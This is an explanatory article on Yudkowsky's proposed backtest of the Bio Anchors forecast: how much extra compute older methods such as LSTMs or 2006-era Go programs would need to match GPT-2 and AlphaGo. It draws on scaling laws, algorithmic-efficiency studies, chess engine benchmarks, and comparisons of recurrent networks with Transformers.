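# How much compute older AI methods would need to match GPT-2 and AlphaGo

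## The question, and the forecast it was meant to test

AI systems get better because developers use more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same amount. One way to measure how much better methods help is to work out how much more computing power an older method would have needed to match a newer system.

The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed two comparisons of this kind on 1 December 2021. An influential forecast of the time assumed that better algorithms halve the computing power a task needs every two to three years. If so, argued Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, it should be possible to:

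- train a recurrent or convolutional network from before the Transformer, with no other technique invented after 2017, to the level of GPT-2 with only about twice GPT-2's compute;
- play Go at a professional level with the technology of 2006 and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power.

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. AlphaGo is a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat professional Go players in 2015 and 2016. Yudkowsky meant readers to find both propositions absurd and therefore to doubt the forecast.

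### Training a system and running it

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into a system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. For some older models, *Estimation*, the guide to the research institute Epoch AI's database of AI models, counts whole-number operations instead. FLOP measures total operations, while FLOP per second measures hardware speed. A slow computer can reach the same total as a fast one by running for longer.

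Developers spend compute on training a system, when it learns from examples, and on running the finished system to produce each answer or move. Training can take vastly more. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Biological Anchors* gives the example of GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2. A medium-sized computer is enough to run GPT-3, but training it on the same computer would take tens to hundreds of years.

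Yudkowsky's two cases concern different stages. Bringing a network to GPT-2's level means training it. Playing Go with a given amount of computing power seems to mean running a program, and the Go programs of 2006 did little or no training. Yudkowsky recalls that chess programs in the 1980s simply ran a search procedure that somebody had written. The forecast he was attacking dealt with training compute, so it applies only loosely to Go.

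### The methods in the two cases

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters slightly with each example, in the direction that reduces the network's error.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one item at a time. In text, it combines each new word x(t) with a fixed-size memory h(t−1) to produce an updated memory, h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)). Information from 500 words back has to survive 500 of these updates. Plain RNNs train badly over such distances because the error signal travels back through the same steps and shrinks or grows too large on the way. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, eases the problem by adding a separate memory cell, usually with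 small learned gates that control how much of the cell's old content to keep, how much to add and how much to pass on. LSTMs led language modelling until about 2017, but they still have to finish each step before starting the next, which leaves much of a modern parallel chip idle.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filter at every position of an image or a sequence. One layer combines only a few neighbouring positions, and each further layer widens that range. With a filter three positions wide, each layer adds two positions, so ten layers cover 21. The network can process all positions at once. Reusing the same filter suits Go because a local pattern of stones means much the same in one corner of the board as in another. CNNs are an older method in the GPT-2 comparison but the newer one in the Go comparison, because AlphaGo's own networks were convolutional.

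The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, replaces the fixed-size memory with attention. For each position in the text, a model that predicts the next word scores every earlier position, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of what those positions hold. A word 500 places back is then one step away instead of 500, and the network handles all positions in parallel during training, but the number of pairs to score grows with the square of the text's length. Attention is older than the Transformer. Recurrent translation systems were using it by 2015, so on a strict reading of Yudkowsky's terms, an LSTM with attention would qualify.

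Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method for choosing moves that, in its original form, needs no neural network. The program keeps a tree of possible continuations. It walks down the tree along moves that have done well so far or that it has hardly tried, adds a new position at the end, plays the game out from there with random or nearly random moves, and records the winner at every position along the path. After many thousands of simulated games, it plays the move it has explored most. MCTS suited Go because it didn't need a formula for judging unfinished positions, and nobody had managed to write a good one. Programmers first applied it successfully to Go in 2006, so the "2006 levels of technology" in Yudkowsky's test include the first MCTS programs but exclude nearly everything that people later added to them.

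### What GPT-2 and AlphaGo achieved, and their compute

GPT-2 is a Transformer whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text in about 40 gigabytes of web pages. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent prose, and it set records on seven of eight language-modelling tests without training on any of them.

OpenAI's paper does not report GPT-2's training compute. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, put it below 10²³ FLOP. A rough calculation gives a closer estimate. Training a Transformer takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text come to about 10 billion tokens. With 1.5 billion parameters, one pass through the text takes 6 × 1.5 billion × 10 billion, or roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. OpenAI did not publish the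 number of passes, but twenty would bring the total to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is small by present standards, and Barnett (2025), who studied how limits on compute would affect research into better algorithms, used GPT-2's total as an example of a stringent cap.

AlphaGo combined MCTS with two kinds of convolutional network. A policy network proposes likely moves so that the search can skip the others, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained the policy network on the games of human experts and then by having it play against itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, a professional ranked 2 dan on a scale of 1 to 9, by five games to none. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, reported this as the first time a computer had beaten a human professional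 in the full-sized game, which people had thought was at least ten years away. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. "Pro-level Go" could mean matching either Fan or Lee, who was much stronger.

Published work also gives limits on AlphaGo's training compute more readily than a figure. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) describe a new class of very large training runs that begins with AlphaGo in late 2015. Their trend line for that class starts near 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, but AlphaGo's own compute could be above or below the line. Rahman and colleagues found that two later DeepMind programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were the first models above 10²³ FLOP and used over ten times the compute of any earlier model. The AlphaGo of 2015 and 2016 must therefore have used less than a tenth of the compute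 its successors did.

The hardware AlphaGo played on is better documented. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Wikipedia's article on the match, lists 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips for the match against Fan Hui, and about the same computing power for the match against Lee. DeepMind also had a version that ran on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips, and the large version beat it in 77% of their games. The baseline changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on which version counts as "AlphaGo", which is more than the multiplier of 8 to 16 that Yudkowsky attached to it.

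### The forecast: Bio Anchors

The forecast comes from a report, known as Bio Anchors, that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She announced it on the forum LessWrong in September 2020 (Cotra, 2020, *Draft report on AI timelines*). The report estimates when somebody will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The main unknown is how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra drew six guesses, or anchors, from biology. As Epoch AI summarises them, they run from about 10²⁸ FLOP, an adjusted estimate of what one human brain computes between birth and the age of 32, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She weighted the guesses and assumed that better algorithms would reduce the compute needed, that compute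 would get cheaper and that budgets would grow. She estimated an even chance that somebody could afford the training by about 2052.

Yudkowsky picked out the shrinking compute requirement. Cotra's main evidence for it was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained a series of image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019. By 2019 the best of them needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the network that had set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. The requirement had therefore halved about every 16 months.

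Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not yet on a transformative system, which might also need progress on several partly separate problems such as vision, language and motor control. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints the passage, in which she admits she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She settled on halving times of 3 to 3.5 years for the anchors that need less compute and 2 years for those that need more. She also capped the total reduction in compute, at a factor of 100 for the anchor that needs the least and 100,000 for evolution. These assumptions are usually shortened to "every two to three years", as in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

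### From the halving time to the multipliers

If the compute for a fixed task halves every H years, then a method T years older should need

M = 2^(T/H)

times as much compute for the same result. Yudkowsky does not show his working, but his figures follow from this formula with some rounding. From the Transformer in 2017 to GPT-2 in 2019 is two years, or about one halving, which gives 2. From 2006 to AlphaGo is nine or ten years, and three to four halvings give 8 to 16. He then adds a broader claim. From 2006 to 2021 the assumption implies that the field became around 50 times more efficient at turning computation into intelligence, so that techniques from before deep learning should reproduce any feat of 2021 with about 50 times the compute.

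The figures are not equally firm. The table shows the formula's output across the range of halving times.

| Period | Years | Halving every 2 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 3 years | Yudkowsky's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer to GPT-2, 2017–2019 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | about 2 |
| 2006 to the Fan Hui match, 2015 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 8 | 8–16 |
| 2006 to the Lee Sedol match, 2016 | 10 | 32 | 16 | 10 | 8–16 |
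| 2006 to 2021 | 15 | 181 | 64 | 32 | around 50 |

The choice of halving time hardly matters over two years, where Yudkowsky's figure of 2 is at the generous end, but it matters a good deal over a decade. A two-year halving time gives 23 to 32 for Go, well above his range of 8 to 16, which covers only the slower halving times the forecast assumes. His figure of 50 corresponds to a halving time of about 2.7 years, or an improvement of 30% a year. Astral Codex Ten summarizes Cotra's assumption as the same 30% and compares it with a measured rate of about 200% in the years since.

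With the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured, the multipliers become roughly 3 for GPT-2, 110 to 180 for Go and 2,400 for the fifteen years to 2021. Cotra's forecast therefore looks so bad in the backtest partly because she cautiously assumed a slower rate. More recent estimates for language models are faster still. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three that imply halving times of 6 to 8 months. At that pace, two years of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 8 to 16, so a pre-Transformer network that needed ten times GPT-2's compute would fit a forecast based on that rate.

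Hernandez and Brown measured how little compute new networks need to match an old result. Yudkowsky inverted that ratio to estimate how much compute old methods would need to match a new result. The two ratios are equal only if old and new methods improve with extra compute at the same rate, all the way up to the newer level of performance, and the formula doesn't show this assumption. If the old method improves more slowly, the multiplier it needs grows with the target, and if it stops improving before it reaches the target, no amount of extra compute is enough.

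### An argument inside a dialogue

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a fictional dialogue and reports no experiment. A character called Eliezer argues first with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had predicted human-level machines from trends in hardware, and later with a character who stands for Open Philanthropy. Eliezer objects that the builders of advanced AI will find a different route from the one in the report, not just a faster version of it. The Open Philanthropy character suggests that the halving every two to three years already accounts for this, and Eliezer responds with the two test cases.

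They are a reduction to absurdity, which grants an assumption, derives something nobody believes, and so rejects the assumption. The opponent denies that the model implies any such thing and insists that it explains the past very well. Eliezer asks how. In place of the opponent's answer, Yudkowsky put a note that "Eliezer cannot predict what they will say here", after which Eliezer says he is unconvinced. He argues that in hindsight one can always find some trend that events followed, and he doubts that anyone using the model at the time would have picked the right one in advance.

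An argument of this form is only as strong as the reader's certainty that the consequences are false. Yudkowsky gives some grounds for that certainty about the technology of 2006. Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were only then starting to publish a way of training networks several layers deep, and before that, he writes, wider networks helped little and deeper ones did not work. His best illustration is the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings. The winning entry of 2007 averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. Today it would seem more natural to train one large model with the same compute, but in 2007 there was no standard way to get better results by using much more compute.

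Historical training runs support him on the size of the leap. Sevilla and colleagues fit a line to the training compute of machine-learning systems from 1952 to 2010, and it ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly ten million times as much. Anyone who claims that 2006 methods would have matched modern systems with 50 times modern compute is extrapolating far beyond anything the methods' inventors could try.

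He offers no such grounds for the GPT-2 case. LSTMs in 2017 were a mature technology that already ran on modern chips, and it is not obvious that a factor of 2, or 5, is ridiculous for them. The two tests use the same formula but have little else in common. Astral Codex Ten reads the passage as saying that Cotra's number covers ordinary improvements but not changes of paradigm. On that reading, Go is the better example, because deep learning arrived between 2006 and AlphaGo, while the GPT-2 case spans a single change of architecture. Within days, commenters on the essay disputed the inference from old results to new ones.

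### An earlier version of the question, and the state of the tests

Members of LessWrong had already discussed a similar comparison in a thread on algorithms versus compute. The questioner asked which of two models would perform better. The first was a cutting-edge vision or language model from 2000, given the compute and data of about 2020. The second was a model from 2020, trained with only as much compute as its training cost would have bought in 2000.

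One respondent, pointing to LSTMs, guessed that the old model on new hardware would win easily. LSTMs dated from 1997 and produced the best language models until 2017, so a researcher in 2000 already had the essential design. But the respondent noted that late LSTMs had picked up attention and other additions whose value was unclear. Another respondent expected both models to be poor. Most people in 2000 modelled language with n-grams, tables of how often short runs of words occur, which gain little from extra compute. A Transformer limited to the compute used for n-grams would probably not work at all. On this view, the best algorithm depends on how much compute is available, much as the fastest way to multiply two matrices depends on their size.

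The question in the thread was only which side would win. An LSTM could beat a Transformer given little compute by a wide margin and still need 2 or 200 times GPT-2's compute to match GPT-2. Yudkowsky's version is more demanding because it specifies both the performance target and the compute multiplier.

Nobody appears to have published a run of either test as he stated it. Expense is hardly the obstacle to the GPT-2 test. Twice GPT-2's compute is about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Rahman and colleagues put the cost of 10²³ FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so 4% of that would cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars at the low end, though a recurrent network would use the chips less efficiently and cost more. The Go test is harder to run, because eight to sixteen times AlphaGo's hardware in the Fan Hui match is some 10,000 to 19,000 processors and 1,400 to 2,800 graphics chips,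 and programmers in 2006 did not write their software for machines like that. Researchers have run parts of the comparison. They have trained LSTMs and Transformers side by side at smaller sizes, and played old game programs on far more computing power than the original programmers had.

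## How to calculate the compute an older method would need

Researchers have compared old and new methods in different ways. Some comparisons measure how little compute a new network needs to match an old one. Others measure how badly an old program loses to a new one on the same machine, and many give only the error of two methods at a few sizes. To check Yudkowsky's factors of 2 and 8 to 16 against these results, a reader has to convert the results to a common ratio and know the level of performance at which each one holds.

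### The matching multiplier and the compute-equivalent gain

Yudkowsky's figures are matching multipliers. A matching multiplier is the compute an older method needs to reach a given result, divided by the compute the newer method used to reach it. If a Transformer reaches some level of performance with 10²⁰ FLOP and an LSTM needs 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match it, the multiplier at that level is 5.

Researchers more often report a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the compute needed for the same performance. An innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss (the error in predicting the next piece of text) has a gain of 2 (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models*). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new method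 with C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as the old method with C FLOP. If f(10²⁰) is 5, the new method needs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the old one with 10²⁰.

Both quantities are the old method's compute divided by the new method's at equal performance, so it is tempting to read one off as the other. But the C in f(C) is the old method's compute, while the backtest starts from the new method's. GPT-2 took very roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the question is what an LSTM would need to match it. The value f(2 × 10²¹) answers a different question, namely how much less a Transformer needs to match an LSTM that had 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The value the backtest calls for is f at the LSTM's own compute, which is the unknown. In symbols, the multiplier M at new-method compute C satisfies

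M(C) = f(M(C) × C).

The mix-up causes no error if f is constant, but it makes the older method look closer than it is if f grows with compute.

On a graph of performance against compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and one curve for each method, the compute ratio is the horizontal distance between the curves. That distance can vary with the level of performance. An old-milestone test measures it at the level of an older result, by finding how much less compute the newer method needs to get there. A new-milestone test measures it at the higher level of a newer result, by finding how much more compute the older method needs. Yudkowsky's two propositions are new-milestone tests. Old-milestone tests take far less compute to run, because the experimenter only has to train a modern system with a small amount of compute.

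### Three ways the multiplier can behave

Over a wide range of budgets, the loss of a language model follows a simple curve:

L = E + A·C^(−a).

E is the loss that remains no matter how much compute developers use, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The rest is excess loss. A sets its size, and the scaling exponent a sets how fast it falls as compute C grows. The curve gives the lowest loss a method can reach with each amount of compute when its users choose the network size and the amount of data well. The loss of a fixed-size network levels off sooner, so a fair test has to let the older method use larger networks as compute grows.

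Suppose the old method has the constants A and a, the new one has B and b, and both have the same floor. The new method uses C FLOP. The old method matches it with X FLOP, where

A·X^(−a) = B·C^(−b).

Solving for X and dividing by C gives the multiplier:

M = X/C = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1).

If the exponents are equal, the last term is 1 and the multiplier is (A/B)^(1/a) for any value of C, so old-milestone and new-milestone tests give the same answer. Yudkowsky assumes equal exponents in his figures.

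If the old method has the smaller exponent, b/a is greater than 1 and the multiplier grows with C without limit, but the old method can still match any result the new one reaches with enough compute.

If the old method has a higher floor, it cannot match the new method beyond a certain point. If G is the difference between the floors, the old method has to reduce its excess loss to B·C^(−b) − G, where B·C^(−b) is the new method's excess loss. Once the new method's excess loss has fallen to G, the old method would need zero excess loss, which no finite amount of compute can achieve. Gundlach and colleagues note that f has no value in such cases, though they use a single floor for LSTMs and Transformers. Sharing a floor is reasonable if the uncertainty lies in the text itself. N-grams are a clear exception, since a table of three-word sequences can't use anything more than two words back, however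 much compute is used to build it.

A small difference in exponents adds up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two methods have the same floor and perform equally well at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The old one has an exponent of 0.05 and the new one 0.06, so ten times more compute removes 11% of the old method's excess loss and 13% of the new one's. At 10²¹ FLOP, after five tenfold increases, the new method's excess loss has shrunk by a factor of 10^(5 × 0.06) = 10^0.3, or about 2. The old method needs 0.3/0.05 = 6 tenfold increases to achieve the same reduction. It therefore needs 10²² FLOP to match the new method's 10²¹, a multiplier of 10.

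| Compute C (FLOP) | Compute the old method needs to match the new one at C | Matching multiplier | Gain f(C), where the old method has C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 1 | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁰ | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 10²¹ | 10²² | 10 | 6.8 |
| 10²² | 1.6 × 10²³ | 16 | 10 |
| 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40 | 22 |

The last column shows the error from confusing the two indices. Someone who looked up f at 10²¹ would report a factor of 6.8 instead of the correct 10 for the backtest. Below 10¹⁶ FLOP, the old method would be better, which is consistent with Ho and colleagues' observation that LSTMs and convolutional networks can be more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

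These curves are very flat, so small errors in loss become large errors in compute. At 10²¹ FLOP, the old method's excess loss is only 12% above the new one's, but closing that gap takes ten times the compute. The result is even more sensitive to the exponents. If the old method's exponent were 0.048 instead of 0.05, it would need 18 times the compute, and if it were 0.052, it would need 6 times. For the multiplier at 10²¹ FLOP to stay at Yudkowsky's figure of 2, the new method's exponent could be at most 6% larger than the old one's.

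A higher floor is hard to recognise in advance because, over the range of compute an experimenter could realistically measure, it looks much like a difference in exponents. If both methods have an exponent of 0.06 and an excess loss of 1 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but the old method's floor is 0.1 higher, the multiplier is about 6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 41 at 10²¹ and 400 at 10²⁴. It becomes infinite only near 5 × 10³² FLOP, far beyond any training run.

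A gain is scale-dependent if it changes with the amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a method with a gain of 2 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the gain is constant, it is still 2 at 10²⁵ FLOP, and one experiment at any size is enough to find it. If it is scale-dependent, it might be 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP, and only experiments at many sizes would show the increase. By the formula above, the gain would rise that much if the older method's exponent were 27% smaller than the new one's.

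Published results have not settled which of these cases applies to language models in general. Ho and colleagues fitted statistical models to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their preferred version assumes that better algorithms are equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale, but versions in which the exponents change over time predicted held-out results almost as well. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, their estimates imply a gain of about 22,000-fold, but no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. They don't find this surprising, because early researchers probably didn't train models with that much compute. The largest gains in the literature are therefore calculated from an assumed curve, which nobody has checked by running the old methods.

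### AlexNet: a test at an old milestone

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), the study behind Cotra's estimate, measured compute directly, and it shows how much the result depends on details even without extrapolation. The target was the accuracy of AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown's copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then trained a dozen later architectures from scratch, mostly with public code and its suggested settings, and recorded when each first reached that accuracy. The compute for each is the number of operations per picture, times the number of pictures in the training set, times the number of passes through the set.

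GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. Later designs needed 11, 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the pictures than AlexNet, and each pass used half as much compute. Each of GoogLeNet's passes used more than twice as much compute as AlexNet's, but it needed 11 times fewer of them.

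Hernandez and Brown point out that the gain would have been 30 rather than 44 if AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 of its 90 passes, when it had already reached 78.8%. Lowering the target by 0.3 percentage points therefore reduces the answer by about a third. The same training run suggests why it is hard to calculate how much compute an older method would need to match a newer one. The last 28 passes increased AlexNet's compute by 45% and improved its accuracy by 0.3 points, while ResNet-50, a network from 2015, reaches 92.9%. More passes alone would evidently not have taken AlexNet there. A larger AlexNet might have got further, but Hernandez and Brown did not try to find out how much compute it would have needed.

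Testing against an old milestone can also miss progress altogether. VGG-11, published two years after AlexNet, ended up more accurate but needed more compute to reach every level of accuracy AlexNet could reach, so by this test it was a step backwards. Later networks are often too big for such a modest target. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, it reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute.

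Their results for translation are closer to Yudkowsky's GPT-2 case. A Transformer matched Seq2Seq, a recurrent system from 2014, with 61 times less compute, and it matched GNMT, Google's recurrent system from 2016, with 9 times less. Here too the Transformer had to reach scores that the recurrent systems had already achieved, so the results don't show how much compute those systems would have needed to match the best Transformer.

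Hernandez and Brown were aware of the difference. They argue that the biggest savings often come when a new method first makes something possible, and that nobody observes those savings because nobody runs the old method at the necessary scale. In their example, scaling up DQN, a 2013 DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games, to AlphaGo's level at Go could "easily have needed 1000x or more" of AlphaGo's compute. This figure is a guess, and DQN wasn't designed for Go, but 1000x is a hundred times the multiplier that Yudkowsky derived from Cotra's assumption.

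Even so, they used the old-milestone figure to estimate a new-milestone quantity. They define "effective compute" by how much more compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no better algorithms. They used a factor of 25 for the contribution of better algorithms, which was the gain at AlexNet's level up to 2018. Multiplied by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs, this gave a 7.5-million-fold increase. They thought 25 was probably too low, because new capabilities might account for a further factor of 100 or more. Where the old runs would cost too much, they recommend extrapolating the older method's scaling curve. That is the right calculation for the backtest, though the result is sensitive to the exponents, as the worked example shows.

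### Chess: the same comparison in both directions

Chess programs offer a chance to measure the asymmetry directly. The older ones also resemble the Go programs of 2006 in relying on search rather than training. In July 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had helped with Cotra's report, offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that he described in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*

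Christiano proposed two matches between an old chess engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter cuts the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter raises the old engine's compute until it catches up. He expected the two results to differ, because programmers design engines for the computers they have. He suggested that the new engine might need only 1% of the old hardware's compute in the first match, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the modern hardware's compute in the second.

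In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong contributor Hippke slowed down Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess engine, and found that it would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov on a desktop PC from 1994. IBM had needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. The modern engine needed two or three orders of magnitude less compute, but the saving shrank on still slower machines, where no algorithm can do very much.

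Christiano used later graphs by Hippke to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. In a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten, he concluded that modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute Fritz used. He gave no figure for how much compute an older program would need to reach the strength of 2015 engines, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up" that far. A 50-fold gain over about twenty years means that the compute needed halved every three and a half years, which is close to the slowest rate Cotra assumed. A forecaster who inverted that rate would have expected Fritz to match modern engines with 50 times their compute.

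Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) and the comments below it contain enough data to estimate the size of that error for a different pair of engines. Rebel 6 was a strong program of the mid-1990s, and Stockfish 13 came out in 2021. Stockfish needed to examine only 20,000 positions per move to play as well as Rebel did with 16 million, an 800-fold gain at Rebel's level. When Hippke let both engines examine about 17.5 million positions per move, Stockfish won 1,893 of the 1,911 games and drew the other 18.

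Rebel had an Elo rating of 2,415 on a PC from 1994. Running it on the server, with about 200 times as much compute, raised its rating by only 274 points, or 36 for each doubling. Hippke found that this still left it 941 points behind Stockfish, give or take 63. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player scores about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. If further doublings added as much, Rebel would need another 26 to close the gap, or about 70 million times as much compute. Given the margin of error, the factor could be as low as one million, but each doubling adds less as engines get faster, so even 70 million may be too low. The difference in compute between the two programs is therefore a factor of 800 at Rebel's level of play, but a factor of millions at Stockfish's.

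Hippke also compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, and there the asymmetry almost disappears. The 2013 version needed about 32 times the compute to match the 2021 version. In a trial of only ten games, Hippke had to slow down the 2021 version by a factor of about 27 to match the 2013 version. One constant multiplier is a good approximation for closely related programs eight years apart. Yudkowsky's GPT-2 test covers an even shorter period, but the two methods in it are not closely related.

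Since version 12, Stockfish has judged positions with a small neural network. This gives the 2021 version an advantage, but these figures leave out the compute used to train the network. Christiano had preferred Stockfish 8 for that reason.

### What a test has to fix

Two careful experimenters could run Yudkowsky's test and get very different multipliers because they had filled in its terms differently. Five choices matter most.

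The calculation depends partly on the cut-off date for techniques. Yudkowsky rules out anything invented after 2017, so his test is about what people knew then. Most researchers want to isolate the effect of the architecture, so they give the old network a modern training procedure. Gundlach and colleagues' "pre-Transformer" LSTM, for instance, splits text into pieces with GPT-2's tokenizer, which dates from 2019. Such an experiment is a fair test of the LSTM's design, but it overstates what the technology of 2017 could do.

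Training data can matter as much as the network. GPT-2 learned from a new collection of web pages, and it is unclear whether "techniques" includes how OpenAI selected them. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, since both let a model learn as much from fewer words. The chess equivalent is stored knowledge, such as tables of solved endgames. Christiano wanted to exclude such tables if producing them took more compute than the old engine's makers could have obtained. The same question applies to a Go program that consults records of past games.

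The comparison also depends on tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a network's parameters. Hernandez and Brown found that many of their newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at the moment the learning rate dropped. Lowering it smoothly instead often increased the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. One minor setting can therefore change the result by as much as the whole multiplier in Yudkowsky's GPT-2 test. An old method run with default settings will look worse than it is if the new one has had months of tuning.

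The calculation also needs an explicit unit. Hernandez and Brown measured a ten-fold saving in the FLOP needed to reach ResNet-50's accuracy, but entrants in a public competition cut the cost in dollars by a factor of 184, because chips had improved, prices had fallen and programmers had learned to keep the hardware busy. Recurrent networks use parallel chips poorly, so an LSTM that needed only twice the FLOP could take much more than twice as long to train. FLOP is also a poor unit for classical game programs, which mostly work with whole numbers. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke counted positions per second instead. Running Stockfish 8, a PC processor from 2021 examines about 71 million positions per second, and one from 1995 examines about 6,000.

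Finally, the experimenter has to decide what counts as "GPT-2 levels of performance". It could mean the same average loss, the same scores on OpenAI's language-modelling tests, or an equal ability to continue a story over several paragraphs. An LSTM might match GPT-2 on one of these measures but not another. Ho and colleagues warn that Transformers may handle long contexts better than recurrent networks, so a test on passages of more than 1,000 tokens could show a larger advantage for Transformers than a test on short ones.

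## Recurrent networks against Transformers: the measured gap

Yudkowsky's first case supposes that an LSTM could match GPT-2 with about twice GPT-2's compute. Nobody has run that test, but researchers have compared older networks with Transformers in language, translation and speech. They found that the Transformer needs less compute at all but the smallest sizes. Their estimates of the gap range from under 10 times to over 1,000 times, and much of the disagreement is about whether the gap is a fixed factor or grows with compute.

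### Why an LSTM might fall behind

Even in tiny networks, an LSTM's fixed-size memory holds far less than a Transformer's attention can access. The largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained carries 768 numbers from one token to the next. Their largest Transformer has 16 layers, and attention in each layer uses two sets of 256 numbers for every position, which adds up to about a million numbers after 128 tokens.

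An LSTM layer whose memory cell holds u numbers has about 8u² weights (Droppo and Elibol, 2021, *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*), because every part of the memory helps to update every other part. Doubling the memory therefore quadruples the layer's compute for each token.

Attention also adds computation, but the proportion is small in large networks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula in which looking back over a window of n tokens adds a fraction n/(12d) to the operations that the network's weights require, where d is the network's width. GPT-2 is 1,600 wide and has a window of 1,024 tokens, so attention adds only about 5%. In a network 32 wide, the same window would add 270%. This overhead is one reason an LSTM can be more efficient at very small sizes.

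*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer largely to eliminate step-by-step processing, and the smaller of its two models trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs. Counting how many times more FLOP an LSTM needs to match a Transformer leaves out the time lost because the LSTM must finish each step before starting the next, but it does reflect the LSTM's difficulty in learning from distant words.

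### OpenAI's comparison on GPT-2's kind of text

The experiment closest to Yudkowsky's case dates from January 2020, almost two years before he wrote. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on WebText2, an extended version of GPT-2's training text with about 23 billion tokens, and gave both a context window of 1,024 tokens. Their largest Transformer had 1.5 billion parameters, the same as GPT-2.

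The LSTMs did as well as Transformers with the same number of parameters near the start of a passage, but fell behind further in. LSTM loss stopped improving before the hundredth token, while Transformer loss kept falling to the end of the window. More than 90% of the positions in a 1,024-token window come after the LSTMs levelled off, so those positions largely determine the average loss.

LSTMs match Transformers at the start of a passage, but this may overstate the LSTMs' ability. Kaplan and colleagues also trained Transformers with a window of only eight tokens, and modest-sized ones beat their largest long-window models on the earliest tokens because they could devote all their capacity to those tokens. A long-window Transformer that matches an LSTM at the start of a passage is using most of its capacity for later tokens.

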